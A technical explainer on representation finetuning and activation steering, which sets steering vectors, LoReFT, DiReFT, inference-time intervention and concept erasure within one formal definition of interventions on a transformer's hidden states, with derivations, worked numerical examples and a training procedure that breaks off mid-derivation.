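# Representation finetuning: activation steering and trained edits as interventions on a model's hidden states

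## Hidden states, steering and the common definition of an intervention

Representation finetuning adapts a trained language model by editing its hidden states, the vectors it computes while processing text. The model's weights, the numbers set during its original training, don't change. *ReFT* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and defined it broadly enough to include several older techniques. One is activation steering, in which a researcher adds a chosen vector to a hidden state to push the model's output towards a topic, a tone or a more truthful answer.

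### From tokens to hidden states

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, and passes the list of vectors through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new list of the same length. The vector for one token after one layer is a hidden state, written h, and the token's place in the sequence is its position. Every hidden state in a model has the same number of entries, d, which is 768 in the smallest GPT-2, 1,600 in the largest and 12,288 in GPT-3. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

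A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the hidden state; each computes a vector and adds it on. Leaving aside a normalisation step, a layer does this at every position:

- state after attention = h + attention output
- block output = state after attention + MLP output

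Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it equals the token's embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added at that position. The block output is the value of the sum after a layer has added both of its contributions. The stream has no weights of its own, and anything added to it stays there unless a later layer adds the negative.

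Suppose someone adds a vector v to the hidden state at position p after some layer. At p, v remains in the sum up to the last layer. It also changes what the later layers add, because they compute their contributions from the altered state. Other positions receive the change only through attention. At a later position q, an attention head multiplies the states at q and all earlier positions by a fixed matrix M and takes a weighted sum of the results. If the weights stayed fixed, the edit at p would change the head's output at q by a·Mv, where a is the weight on p. In practice the weights change too, because the head computes them from the states. A single head also transmits only part of v, because heads typically work in 64 or 128 dimensions.

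In models that generate text from left to right, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so an edit at position p never affects the positions before it. An edit made after the last layer doesn't directly affect any other position, because no attention step follows it.

Editing the hidden state at a single position can be enough to steer a whole sentence. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) searched for vectors that make the smallest GPT-2 produce a given sentence. When they added such a vector in the sixth of the model's 12 layers at every generation step, the model reproduced the target sentences perfectly, scoring 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. Adding it only at the first step still gave 99.8, although the vector could then influence later words only through attention and through the words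 already written.

### Finetuning, and cheaper ways to do it

The standard way to adapt a model is full finetuning, which adjusts all of the model's weights by gradient descent to make the desired outputs for a set of examples more probable. This requires a lot of memory and storage. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) puts the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, at 1.2 terabytes, and the storage for each new task's full copy of the model at 350 gigabytes.

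Parameter-efficient finetuning freezes most or all of the original weights and trains a small number of parameters, often under 1% of the model's size. Adapters, an early version, are small trainable networks placed between the existing parts of a layer. Prefix tuning adds trainable vectors that the model attends to as if they were extra tokens before the text. These methods save storage but can slow the model down. Adapters made a mid-sized GPT-2 20 to 30% slower when Hu and colleagues ran it on one short input at a time.

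LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, avoids that delay. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds a trained matrix to it, built as the product of two thin ones:

W + BA

If W is a d × d matrix, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. BA is the same size as W but has rank at most r, so it can change the layer's output in only r independent directions. For d = 12,288 and r = 4, A and B together hold about 98,000 numbers, while W holds 151 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. After training, the user can permanently add BA to W, and the model then runs exactly as fast as before. With r = 4 and updates to two of the attention matrices in each layer, the file stored for a GPT-3 task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

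LoRA has become the usual baseline for parameter-efficient finetuning, and it is hard to beat. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) found that LoRA matched full finetuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. LoRA fell behind when the dataset exceeded the capacity of its parameters, and when it was applied only to the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues had done.

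### Steering in 2022 and 2023

Activation steering came out of research on what models' internal vectors represent, and its early practitioners did not think of it as finetuning. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, who argue that it should count as a form of adaptation, reduce the general procedure to picking a concept, computing a vector for it and adding that vector at chosen layers while the model generates. In symbols the edit is

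h → h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, obtained v by running the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting one set of hidden states from the other. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, took directions that separate true from false answers and added them inside selected attention heads, before the heads' outputs return to the residual stream.

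None of these steering methods involves training the model, and Turner and colleagues do not train the steering vector either. Subramani and colleagues, however, found a vector for each sentence by gradient descent, and one version of Li and colleagues' method takes its direction from a trained classifier. Li and colleagues had no theory for choosing the best strength, α, and recommended that users set it by trial and error, because a stronger push towards truthfulness reduced helpfulness.

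### The definition

By 2024, then, researchers had a collection of edits that differed in how they computed the new hidden state, which tokens they touched and how deep in the network they acted. Wu, Arora and colleagues turned those three differences into the parts of a definition. An intervention is a triple

⟨Φ, P, l⟩

in which Φ is the intervention function, a rule that takes a hidden state of d numbers and returns another of the same size; P is a set of positions; and l is a layer. The model computes layer l as usual. At each position in P, the value Φ(h) then overwrites h, and the other positions keep what they had. Layer l + 1 continues from the altered list. The paper's software makes the edit at the block output.

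A ReFT method is a set of such triples in which no two interventions in the same layer share a position. If two did, the result could depend on which function ran first. Each function has its own parameters, but one triple can cover many positions, which then share those parameters. Wu, Arora and colleagues edited the hidden states of the first few and last few tokens of the prompt. They tried both one function per layer for all those positions and a separate function for each. The number of edited positions is capped, so the extra computation does not grow with the length of the prompt.

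For example, a method might apply two interventions, ⟨Φ₁, {2, 5}, 2⟩ and ⟨Φ₂, {5}, 3⟩, to a four-layer model with a five-token prompt. Both act on position 5, which the restriction allows because they act in different layers. The table compares each hidden state with the one the unedited model would have computed for the same text.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Tokens 3 and 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 (generated) |
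|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | same | same | same | same | same |
| After layer 2 | same | Φ₁ overwrites | same | Φ₁ overwrites | same |
| After layer 3 | same | differs | differ | differs, then Φ₂ overwrites | differs |
| After layer 4 | same | differs | differ | differs | differs |

Tokens 3 and 4 differ from layer 3 onwards because they attend to token 2. Token 1 never changes because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. The model chooses token 6 from the last hidden state at position 5, which both edits have changed. Neither edit is applied at position 6, but from layer 3 onwards its attention draws on altered states at positions 2 to 5, as does that of every later token. Stanford's *What is representation finetuning?* (2024), a plain-language page by the same team, describes this as unexpected, since the team edited only prompt tokens in all its experiments and still gained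 control over long generated texts.

The choice of Φ can matter as much as the choice of place. Suppose each hidden state has three numbers, and layer 2 produces (0, 4, 1) at position 2 and (2, −1, 0.5) at position 5. If Φ₁ adds the vector (0, 3, 0), the results are (0, 7, 1) and (2, 2, 0.5). This is a constant edit, the kind steering vectors make, because it adds the same vector whatever the hidden state is. If Φ₁ instead sets the second number to 2, the results are (0, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 0.5). This edit is input-dependent, because it subtracts 2 at position 2 and adds 3 at position 5. LoReFT, the main method in the ReFT paper, is a trained and more flexible version of this second edit.

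### Why not call it parameter-efficient finetuning?

ReFT methods train few parameters and leave the model frozen, so they may seem to be parameter-efficient finetuning under another name. An earlier common framework for that family also described its methods as changes to hidden states. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) showed that adapters, prefix tuning and LoRA all compute a modification vector Δh and combine it with some vector h inside the network, where h can be the output of any part of a layer. The methods differ in the formula for Δh, the vector that it modifies, whether the formula takes its input from before or after the frozen component, and how Δh and h combine.

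| Method | Formula for Δh | Computed from | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | shrink to r numbers, apply a nonlinear function, expand | the component's output | h + Δh |
| LoRA | shrink to r numbers, expand | the component's input | h + sΔh, with s a fixed scale |
| Prefix tuning | attention over the trained prefix vectors alone | the component's input | (1 − λ)h + λΔh |

Prefix tuning is the least obvious member. Attention outputs a weighted average, which can be split into an average over the real tokens and an average over the prefix. The first is the original output h, the second is Δh, and λ is the share of attention that falls on the prefix. Since Δh is an average over the prefix vectors, their number limits the rank of the edit, as r does in LoRA.

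He et al. used the framework to swap parts between methods. They found that, except when very few parameters were added, changes to the MLP made better use of the added parameters than changes to attention. A hybrid method based on these findings matched full finetuning on news summarisation and English–Romanian translation while training 6.7% as many parameters.

The four respects don't specify which tokens an edit acts on. He and colleagues use "position" to mean the component of the network being modified, and in their scheme an edit acts on every token in the sequence. Wu, Arora and colleagues give this as their main reason for a separate name. They argue that frameworks for parameter-efficient finetuning have no notion of time or sequence, so they cannot describe an edit to the first token in an early layer followed by one to the last token in a later layer. LoRA also cannot act directly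 on the residual stream, since the stream contains no weight matrix to modify.

The argument justifies adding a set of positions to the older framework more clearly than it justifies a separate family. The formulas overlap, since the ReFT paper describes its simpler method, DiReFT, as LoRA applied directly to hidden states at certain positions. The boundary is also unclear. The paper would class RED, which trains a scaling and a shift for each layer, as a kind of adapter because it acts at every position. Yet it also writes Turner and colleagues' steering method as an edit at every position and does not reclassify that method as an adapter. The triple is also narrower in one way, because Φ computes the new hidden state from the old one alone, while LoRA and prefix tuning use the input to a component inside the layer.

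### What a formula can express and what training finds

Methods that share a form can be compared by which changes to the hidden states they can produce. A formula's expressiveness is the range of changes it can produce across all settings of its parameters. In the three-number example, no constant edit could have set the second number to 2 at both positions, even with better training data or a longer run, because one position needed a change of −2 and the other +3.

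A method may be able to express a setting that training does not reach, as LoRA's record shows. Hu and colleagues reasoned that LoRA roughly recovers the expressiveness of full finetuning if one applies it to every weight matrix, trains the bias terms as well and raises r to the rank of the original matrices. Yet Thinking Machines found that LoRA's performance sometimes suffers more than full finetuning's when training uses large batches, and that a higher rank does not close the gap. Since a higher rank can only widen the range of possible updates, the cause is probably how gradient descent behaves on a product of two matrices. *LoFT* (Tastan and colleagues, 2026) kept the update low-rank but changed how the optimiser carries information from one step to the next, which substantially narrowed the gap to full finetuning.

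Other comparisons don't separate which updates a method allows from which of those updates training produces. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different internal structure. That difference could come partly from the updates that LoRA's low-rank formula rules out and partly from which of the allowed updates training produces.

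If a trained edit works, its formula is expressive enough for the task. But a rank-1 edit can fail either because no rank-1 edit would work or because gradient descent missed one that would, and the score alone doesn't show which.

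## How earlier steering methods fit one formula

The LoReFT formula comes from an experiment for finding out what a hidden state represents. A researcher runs a model on a base input and a source input, copies a hidden state from the source run into the base run, and checks whether the output changes. For example, the base input might be "The capital of France is" and the source input "The capital of Italy is". If the model then answers "Rome" to the base input, the copied state probably carries information about the country. Wu, Arora and colleagues took this experiment, called an interchange intervention, from earlier research on the causal role of hidden states.

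A hidden state carries a lot besides the country, so copying the whole of it is a blunt test. A distributed interchange intervention copies only the part that lies in a chosen r-dimensional subspace. A matrix R with r rows and d columns picks out the subspace. Its rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. Multiplying a hidden state by R gives r numbers, its coordinates in the subspace, and multiplying r coordinates by the transpose Rᵀ gives a vector of d numbers again. For a base state h and a source state s, the edit is

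h → h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

The bracket contains the difference between the two states along each of the r directions, and the edit adds that difference to h. Afterwards h has the source's coordinates inside the subspace and is unchanged in every direction perpendicular to it. Distributed alignment search finds R by training it to maximize the probability of the expected answer, here "Rome".

### Replacing the swapped value with a learned one

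An interchange intervention needs a source input, and most finetuning tasks don't offer one. No particular sentence has a hidden state that would make a model better at arithmetic wherever someone pasted it in. Wu, Arora and colleagues therefore replaced Rs with Wh + b, a value computed from h itself, and trained W and b. W has the same shape as R, and b holds r numbers:

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

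This is LoReFT, short for low-rank linear subspace ReFT. Because the rows of R are orthonormal, RRᵀ is the identity matrix, and multiplying the result by R gives RΦ(h) = Wh + b. The edit therefore replaces the r coordinates with Wh + b. Wh is computed from all d numbers in h, so the new coordinates can depend on information outside the subspace. The interchange intervention is the special case where W = 0 and b = Rs, which sets the coordinates to the same source value every time.

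DiReFT omits both the subtraction of Rh and the requirement that the rows be orthonormal:

Φ(h) = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced DiReFT as a simplified LoReFT that trains faster but performs somewhat worse. The two formulas express exactly the same functions, although DiReFT appears to add something to h while LoReFT overwrites part of it.

Turning a LoReFT edit into a DiReFT edit only takes a change of names: set W₂ = R and W₁ = W − R. The reverse needs one fact from linear algebra. Any matrix with d rows and r columns, where r is at most d, is the product of a matrix with orthonormal columns and a small r × r matrix. Write W₂ᵀ in this way as RᵀT. Then

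W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b) = Rᵀ(TW₁h + Tb) = Rᵀ[(TW₁ + R)h + Tb − Rh]

which is LoReFT with TW₁ + R in place of W and Tb in place of b. At rank 1, for example, W₂ might be (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, so T = 5 and R = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

Both formulas cover exactly the affine edits whose changes all lie in one r-dimensional subspace. An affine edit adds Mh + c to h, where M is a d × d matrix and c is a vector. We can combine M and c into one matrix by attaching c as an extra column. DiReFT's formula writes this combined matrix as the product of W₂ᵀ, which has r columns, and W₁ with b attached, which has r rows. Such a factorisation exists exactly when the combined matrix has rank r or less.

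Two more variants in the appendix to *ReFT*, h + Rᵀ(Wh + b) and h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b − W₂h), can produce the same set of edits as the first two. Absorbing the missing or extra term into W or W₁ shows this. So if the four formulas score differently in experiments at the same rank, the cause must be in training.

DiReFT has more parameter settings that give the same edit than LoReFT does, which could affect training. In DiReFT, multiplying W₁ and b by any invertible r × r matrix leaves the edit unchanged, as long as W₂ is adjusted to cancel it. In LoReFT, only rotations and reflections of the r coordinates leave the edit unchanged.

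### Adding a fixed vector

Every method of the form h + αv is a special case of rank-1 LoReFT. Let R be v divided by its length |v|, written as a row, and set W = R and b = α|v|. Then Wh cancels −Rh, so the term added to h is Rᵀb = αv.

A constant edit gains nothing from a higher rank, because adding ten steering vectors to one hidden state is the same as adding their sum. Wu, Arora and colleagues also list h + Rᵀb among their variants, and this adds the single vector Rᵀb however many rows R has. Methods that add a fixed vector therefore differ in which vector they add and at which positions and layers, but they can all make the same changes to a single hidden state.

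Later accounts disagree about which positions activation addition edits. In the original method, Turner and colleagues pad the shorter of their two contrasting prompts to the length of the other and subtract the hidden states position by position. This gives a separate vector vᵢ for each position i. They line these vectors up with the start of the user's prompt, multiply them by the steering strength and add them to the input of a chosen layer. The input to layer l is the block output of layer l − 1, so in the notation of triples the method is a set of interventions

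⟨h + αvᵢ, {i}, l − 1⟩

with one triple for each position that the contrasting prompts cover. In the paper's illustration, the user's prompt "I love dogs" fills four positions, counting a marker that opens the text, and the vectors from the prompt "wedding" reach only the first two.

Wu, Arora and colleagues instead describe activation addition as using one vector, the difference between the hidden states at a single position in each contrasting prompt, and adding it at all positions. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an addition at the first token position. This second description holds when each contrasting prompt is a single token, because the opening marker is the same in both prompts and therefore has a difference of zero. For longer prompts, Turner and colleagues' algorithm matches neither description.

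Turner and colleagues found that adding the vectors at later positions steered the model more strongly, but that changing the last position reliably broke the syntax of its output.

Contrastive activation addition, Panickssery and colleagues' own method, replaces the single pair of prompts with hundreds of multiple-choice questions. Each question appears once with the answer letter that matches a behaviour and once with the other letter, and the steering vector is the average difference between the hidden states at the two letters. They add it in one layer, at every position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 7B Chat the effect was largest around layer 13, which gives the triple

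⟨h + αv, every position after the prompt, 13⟩

In the 13B model, steering strengths of −1, 0 and +1 gave the hallucinated answer an average probability of 0.42, 0.54 and 0.78 over 50 test questions. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the figures were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so steering in either direction lowered the score. The 0.03 drop at +1 may well be noise with only 50 questions, but *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes a weakness of constant edits that could make their effects hard to predict. Adding αv takes no account of how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context, so the steering strength alone doesn't determine how the model ends up behaving. The paper treats contrastive activation addition as a longer formula with some terms missing.

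Inference-time intervention also adds fixed vectors, but inside attention heads. To the output of each selected head, Li and colleagues add ασθ, where θ is the head's truthful direction and σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along θ. A fixed matrix Q then maps the head's output into the residual stream. Q is linear, so the shifts simply add up, and the layer as a whole receives one constant vector:

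u = α · (sum of Qσθ over the selected heads)

Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and α = 15 for LLaMA-7B. The edit to each affected layer has rank 1, no matter how many of those heads the layer contains.

The units of α differ between these methods, so its values aren't comparable. In inference-time intervention, an α of 15 means 15 standard deviations. In contrastive activation addition, α = 1 means the size of the average difference between two groups of hidden states, and in activation addition it means the distance between the hidden states of two particular prompts. In the LoReFT form, b = α|v| is the length of the added vector, which can be compared across methods. Comparing b with the length of h shows the relative size of the edit.

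Some of these edits are very large. Turner and colleagues' vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" works well at α = 10 in layer 20 of the largest GPT-2, where it is nearly ten times as long as the hidden state it is added to. They estimate that after the next normalisation step, about 90% of the result comes from the steering vector rather than the prompt. The vector added to the residual stream is constant, but the next layer receives a rescaled state in which everything else has shrunk.

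### Reading the state before changing it

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, also suspected that a fixed vector controls a model less well because it pushes in the same direction for every input. Besides adding or subtracting v, they used two operations that look at h first. One is projection, which removes the component of h along v:

h → h − α((v·h)/|v|²)v

With R equal to v/|v| as before, projection is LoReFT with W = (1 − α)R and b = 0. The component of h along v disappears at α = 1, halves at 0.5, and changes sign at 2. Unlike a constant edit, projection moves h in proportion to the size of this component.

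Setting W = 0 and b to a nonzero value fixes the component at that value, giving h + Rᵀ(b − Rh). Wu, Arora and colleagues call this version input-independent because the target b is the same for every input. The edit is still input-dependent in the sense used here, because the change needed to reach the target varies with h.

Concept erasure removes a concept from the hidden states, often from several directions at once. If k orthonormal directions carry the concept, they become the rows of R and the edit is h − RᵀRh, which is LoReFT at rank k with W = 0 and b = 0. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such method, which learns a nullspace projection, a matrix that keeps only what is perpendicular to the concept's directions. Zou and colleagues point to earlier work in which projecting out the directions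 found by linear classifiers lowered a model's performance on selected tasks, so these edits can change what a model does as well as what a classifier can read from it.

If most hidden states have a component of about 5 along some direction, though, setting it to 0 makes them unusual, and setting it to the average may do less damage. LoReFT can do this by setting b = Rμ, where μ is the average hidden state. It can also measure the concept along one direction and make the correction along another, because W need not point the same way as R.

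The survey also covers more general edits of the form Ah + c, which multiply the hidden state h by a matrix A and then add a vector c. For instance, A can be computed from the covariance of the concept's hidden states and c from their mean. LoReFT can express any such edit, but the rank it needs is the rank of A − I with c attached as an extra column, where I is the identity matrix. For an arbitrary A, that is usually the full d.

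RED is a case where the rank is high even though the method has few parameters. It multiplies every number in the hidden state by a learned scale and then adds a learned shift:

Φ(h) = s × h + b

Here s is a vector of d scales, and × multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The same function acts at every position, and each layer has its own s and b. In the LoReFT form, R is the identity matrix, W has the scales on its diagonal, and the rank is d unless some scales equal 1. For example, with scales (2, 1, 0.5) and no shift, the edit can change the first and third coordinates in any combination but leaves the second unchanged, so it has rank 2.

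The number of parameters is a poor guide to which edits a formula can produce. In LLaMA-7B, where d is 4,096, RED trains 8,192 parameters per layer and a single rank-1 LoReFT function has 8,193, but the two methods share very few edits. A RED edit has rank 1 only if it adds the same vector to every h or changes a single coordinate. Rank-1 LoReFT can move h along any one direction by an amount that depends on all of h, but it can't stretch two coordinates independently. RED can stretch every coordinate independently, but each new value depends only on the old value of the same coordinate.

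Zou and colleagues' other operation doesn't fit the LoReFT formula at any rank:

h → h + α · sign(v·h) · v

This operation adds αv if h points towards v and subtracts αv if h points away from it, so it amplifies whatever tendency is present. The change jumps from −αv to +αv as v·h passes through zero, so the operation can't be affine, because affine functions have no jumps. It is a constant edit on either side of zero, but choosing between the sides takes a nonlinear step. It therefore fits only the general triple, in which Φ may be any function from d numbers to d numbers. The same is true of another method in the survey, which uses a small neural network to predict how far to turn the hidden state.

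### A worked example

If h = (2, 1, 0) and v = (3, 4, 0), then v has length 5, so R = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The component of h along v is Rh = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the part of h perpendicular to v is (2, 1, 0) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 0). Every rank-1 edit along v leaves this perpendicular part unchanged and sets a new value for the component along v.

- Adding v raises the component from 2 to 7 and gives (5, 5, 0).
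- Removing the component leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0).
- Setting the component to 5 gives (0.8, −0.6, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.8, 3.4, 0).

Adding v and setting the component to 5 give similar results here, but different results on a state that already points strongly towards v. For example, the state (5, 5, 0) has a component of 7. Adding v moves it to (8, 9, 0), with a component of 12, while setting the component to 5 moves it to (3.8, 3.4, 0). If the component measured how strongly the model was inclined to refuse a request, adding v would preserve the difference between two requests, while setting the component to 5 would remove it.

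The states h = (2, 1, 0) and h = (2, 1, 4) differ only in the third coordinate, which is perpendicular to v. Both therefore have a component of 2 along v, and the three edits above must change both in the same way. LoReFT can change them differently if W has a nonzero weight on the third coordinate. For example, with W = (0, 0, 1) and b = 0, LoReFT sets the component along v to the value of the third coordinate, which is 0 for the first state and 4 for the second.

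| Edit | W | b | (2, 1, 0) becomes | (2, 1, 4) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add v | R | 5 | (5, 5, 0) | (5, 5, 4) |
| Remove the component along v | 0 | 0 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 4) |
| Set the component to 5 | 0 | 5 | (3.8, 3.4, 0) | (3.8, 3.4, 4) |
| Set the component to the third number | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | (3.2, 2.6, 4) |

In the last row, the edit subtracts 2 from one state's component and adds 2 to the other's. If the third coordinate recorded whether a request was harmful, this edit could make the model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, whereas a constant edit would push both the same way. Because the edit has rank 1, it can compute only one number from h and move h along one line. Rank 2 would let it compute two numbers and move h anywhere in a plane.

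The example also shows why large steering strengths have side effects. Adding 10v to (2, 1, 4) gives (32, 41, 4), which leaves the third coordinate unchanged. But if a layer divides the state by its length before using it, the third coordinate becomes 0.08 instead of the 0.87 it would have been without the edit, so the information there is much weaker.

### Where the fit is loose

The formula describes what happens to one hidden state. The other two parts of the triple, the positions and the layer, match the earlier methods less well.

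In the ReFT definition, P is a set of positions among the n input tokens. Contrastive activation addition edits only the tokens that come after the prompt, so on a strict reading its P would be empty. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) also add their vectors only while the model generates. For RED, Wu, Arora and colleagues write the positions as 1 to n and note in words that it also edits generated tokens, which their definition of P does not cover.

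A simple fix is to let P be a rule, such as "every position after the prompt", that applies to new tokens as they appear. But this gives up one of the advantages of ReFT, which is that the number of edits stays fixed however long the text grows.

The same method can also be applied at different token positions. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports tests of contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but with the vector added at every token position. Its results therefore come from a different intervention than those of Panickssery and colleagues, though Φ is the same.

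Inference-time intervention raises a problem of depth. Its vector u enters the residual stream after attention and before the MLP, not at the block output. Call the state after attention m. Without the edit, the block output is m + MLP(m). With it, the block output is m + u + MLP(m + u), and the difference between the two is

u + MLP(m + u) − MLP(m)

The MLP is nonlinear, so this difference depends on m. In a simple example, the state is a single number, the MLP returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, and u = 2. If m = −3, the block output goes from −3 to −1, a change of 2. If m = 1, it goes from 2 to 6, a change of 4. So an edit that is constant where Li and colleagues make it has an input-dependent effect on the block output. No constant edit at the block output can reproduce that effect, and if two different values of m lead to the same block output, there may be no function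 of the block output that can reproduce it either.

The triple can accommodate this if l specifies a point inside a layer as well as the layer itself. The ReFT software already has a separate setting for the component to edit, which its example sets to the block output. The positions that inference-time intervention edits depend on how it is implemented. Li and colleagues describe applying the shift at the last token and repeating it for each next-token prediction. They also point out that u can go into the bias of the attention output, a vector that the layer adds anyway, so the edit requires almost no extra computation. But a bias acts on every token, so this version also edits the whole prompt.

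Another mismatch is whether the vector in Φ is fixed or computed for each input. Zou and colleagues compute a reading vector once from a set of examples, but they compute a contrast vector separately for each input. They run the input with two opposed instructions, such as one to be honest and one to be dishonest, and take the difference between the hidden states. Changes in one layer can weaken the effect of vectors computed in advance for later layers, so they edit the earliest chosen layer first and then compute the vector for the next one. Wu, Arora and colleagues write the contrast vector as the main direction of variation across a set of prompt pairs, which would make it a fixed vector.

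Zou and colleagues' contrast vector depends on the whole text and on two extra runs of the model, so Φ can't compute it from h alone. The distributed interchange intervention, from which LoReFT descends, has the same problem unless the source stays fixed, so it too fits the definition awkwardly. Zou and colleagues found contrast vectors significantly stronger than reading vectors. This suggests that adapting the edit to the input helps, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula, because contrast vectors also use information from the two extra runs.

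Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), which Zou and colleagues proposed to avoid those runs, falls outside the framework. It attaches LoRA matrices to the model's attention weights and trains them until the model's own hidden states come close to h + αv, where v is a contrast vector. The steering formula serves as the training target, but the method changes the weights. Once a user merges the matrices into the model, nothing edits the hidden states while the model runs. Wu, Arora and colleagues therefore class LoRRA as parameter-efficient finetuning. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which classifies 382 methods, makes a similar distinction between LoRA, which moves the model to a new point in the space of possible weights, and ReFT, which, like adapters and prefixes, first adds something to the network.

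### The methods side by side

The table gives the smallest rank at which LoReFT can express each edit. The positions listed for activation addition and inference-time intervention are those used in the original papers. Concept erasure, like Zou and colleagues' operations, can apply to any set of positions.

| Method | Φ(h) | Rank | Positions | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed interchange intervention | h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh) | r, for a fixed source | chosen positions | input-dependent |
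| LoReFT | h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | r | first and last few prompt tokens | input-dependent |
| DiReFT | h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b) | r | first and last few prompt tokens | input-dependent |
| Activation addition | h + αvᵢ | 1 at each position | start of the prompt, with a separate vector for each position | constant |
| Contrastive activation addition | h + αv | 1 | every token after the prompt | constant |
| Inference-time intervention | h + u, between attention and MLP | 1 at that point | last token, at each generation step | constant where added, input-dependent at the block output |
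| Representation engineering, addition | h ± αv | 1 | chosen set | constant with a reading vector, input-dependent with a contrast vector |
| Representation engineering, projection | h − α((v·h)/\|v\|²)v | 1 | chosen set | input-dependent |
| Representation engineering, sign-based | h + α · sign(v·h) · v | none, not affine | chosen set | input-dependent |
| Concept erasure, k directions | h − RᵀRh | k | chosen set | input-dependent |
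| RED | s × h + b | usually d | every token, including generated ones | input-dependent |

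## How the interventions are obtained and trained

Researchers obtain the intervention function Φ by extraction or optimisation. In extraction, they run the model on example texts, record its hidden states and compute a vector from them, usually by subtraction. In optimisation, they start from an arbitrary Φ, measure how probable the edited model makes a desired output, and adjust Φ by gradient descent to increase that probability. Extraction takes less compute, but it doesn't include a test of whether adding the vector changes what the model writes.

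### Extracting a vector

Activation addition uses the difference between two hidden states, while contrastive activation addition averages such differences. Zou and colleagues compute their reading vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. According to *ReFT*, they pair prompts at random, subtract one prompt's last-token hidden state from the other's in each pair, and take the first principal component of the differences.

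A principal component is only an axis, so the researcher has to choose a length and a sign, which a mean difference already has. Principal component analysis also normally begins by subtracting the mean, which can remove the direction the researcher is looking for. If two pairs have the differences (5, 1) and (5, −1), subtracting their mean of (5, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first principal component then lies along the second coordinate, although both pairs differ mainly along the first. Random pairing avoids this problem because the differences point either way and roughly cancel in the mean.

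The success of steering can depend heavily on which hidden states the vectors come from. Ye and colleagues extracted vectors from three kinds of text: a prompt asking for the behaviour, the same prompt with an answer, and an answer alone. They used either the last token's hidden state or the average over all tokens. A judge model counted a steered response as a success if it showed the behaviour and was readable. The table gives average success rates over three models and four families of tasks.

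| Text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Answers that display the behaviour gave the weakest vectors. Ye and colleagues conclude that the most useful states come from just before the model starts to produce the behaviour, and that a state recorded afterwards mostly reflects what is already in the text. The table shows results for each source after tuning, using the best layers and strength they found.

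Tuning the steering strength α takes most of the compute in extraction, because the calculation that produces the vector doesn't determine α. In the usual procedure, described in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers generate responses at each candidate strength, have a judge model score them and keep the best strength. For the Gemma 2 models, the standard search covers 14 strengths from 2 to 50 and takes hundreds of responses per vector. Most trained vectors go through the same search, but Bao and colleagues avoid it by training the strength together with the direction.

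### One training step

Training keeps the model's weights frozen but backpropagates gradients through them. For text-generation tasks, each LoReFT training example consists of a prompt and a desired answer.

1. The software runs the model on the prompt followed by the correct answer. A single pass yields a prediction for every answer token, each based on the correct earlier tokens and not on the model's own guesses. This is called teacher forcing.
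2. At each chosen layer, Φ edits the hidden states at the chosen prompt positions.
3. The software adds up the negative log-probabilities of the correct answer tokens. If the edited model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.22 = 2.52.
4. A backward pass computes how the loss would change with each number in R, W and b.
5. The optimiser adjusts those three and nothing else.

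Because the edits touch no answer token, they can improve the words after the first only through attention.

In step 4, the backward pass first produces a vector g for each edited position. Its d numbers give the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the edited state Φ(h). Write e for Wh + b − Rh, the change that LoReFT makes to the r coordinates. The gradients are then

- for b: Rg
- for W: (Rg)hᵀ
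- for R: egᵀ − (Rg)hᵀ

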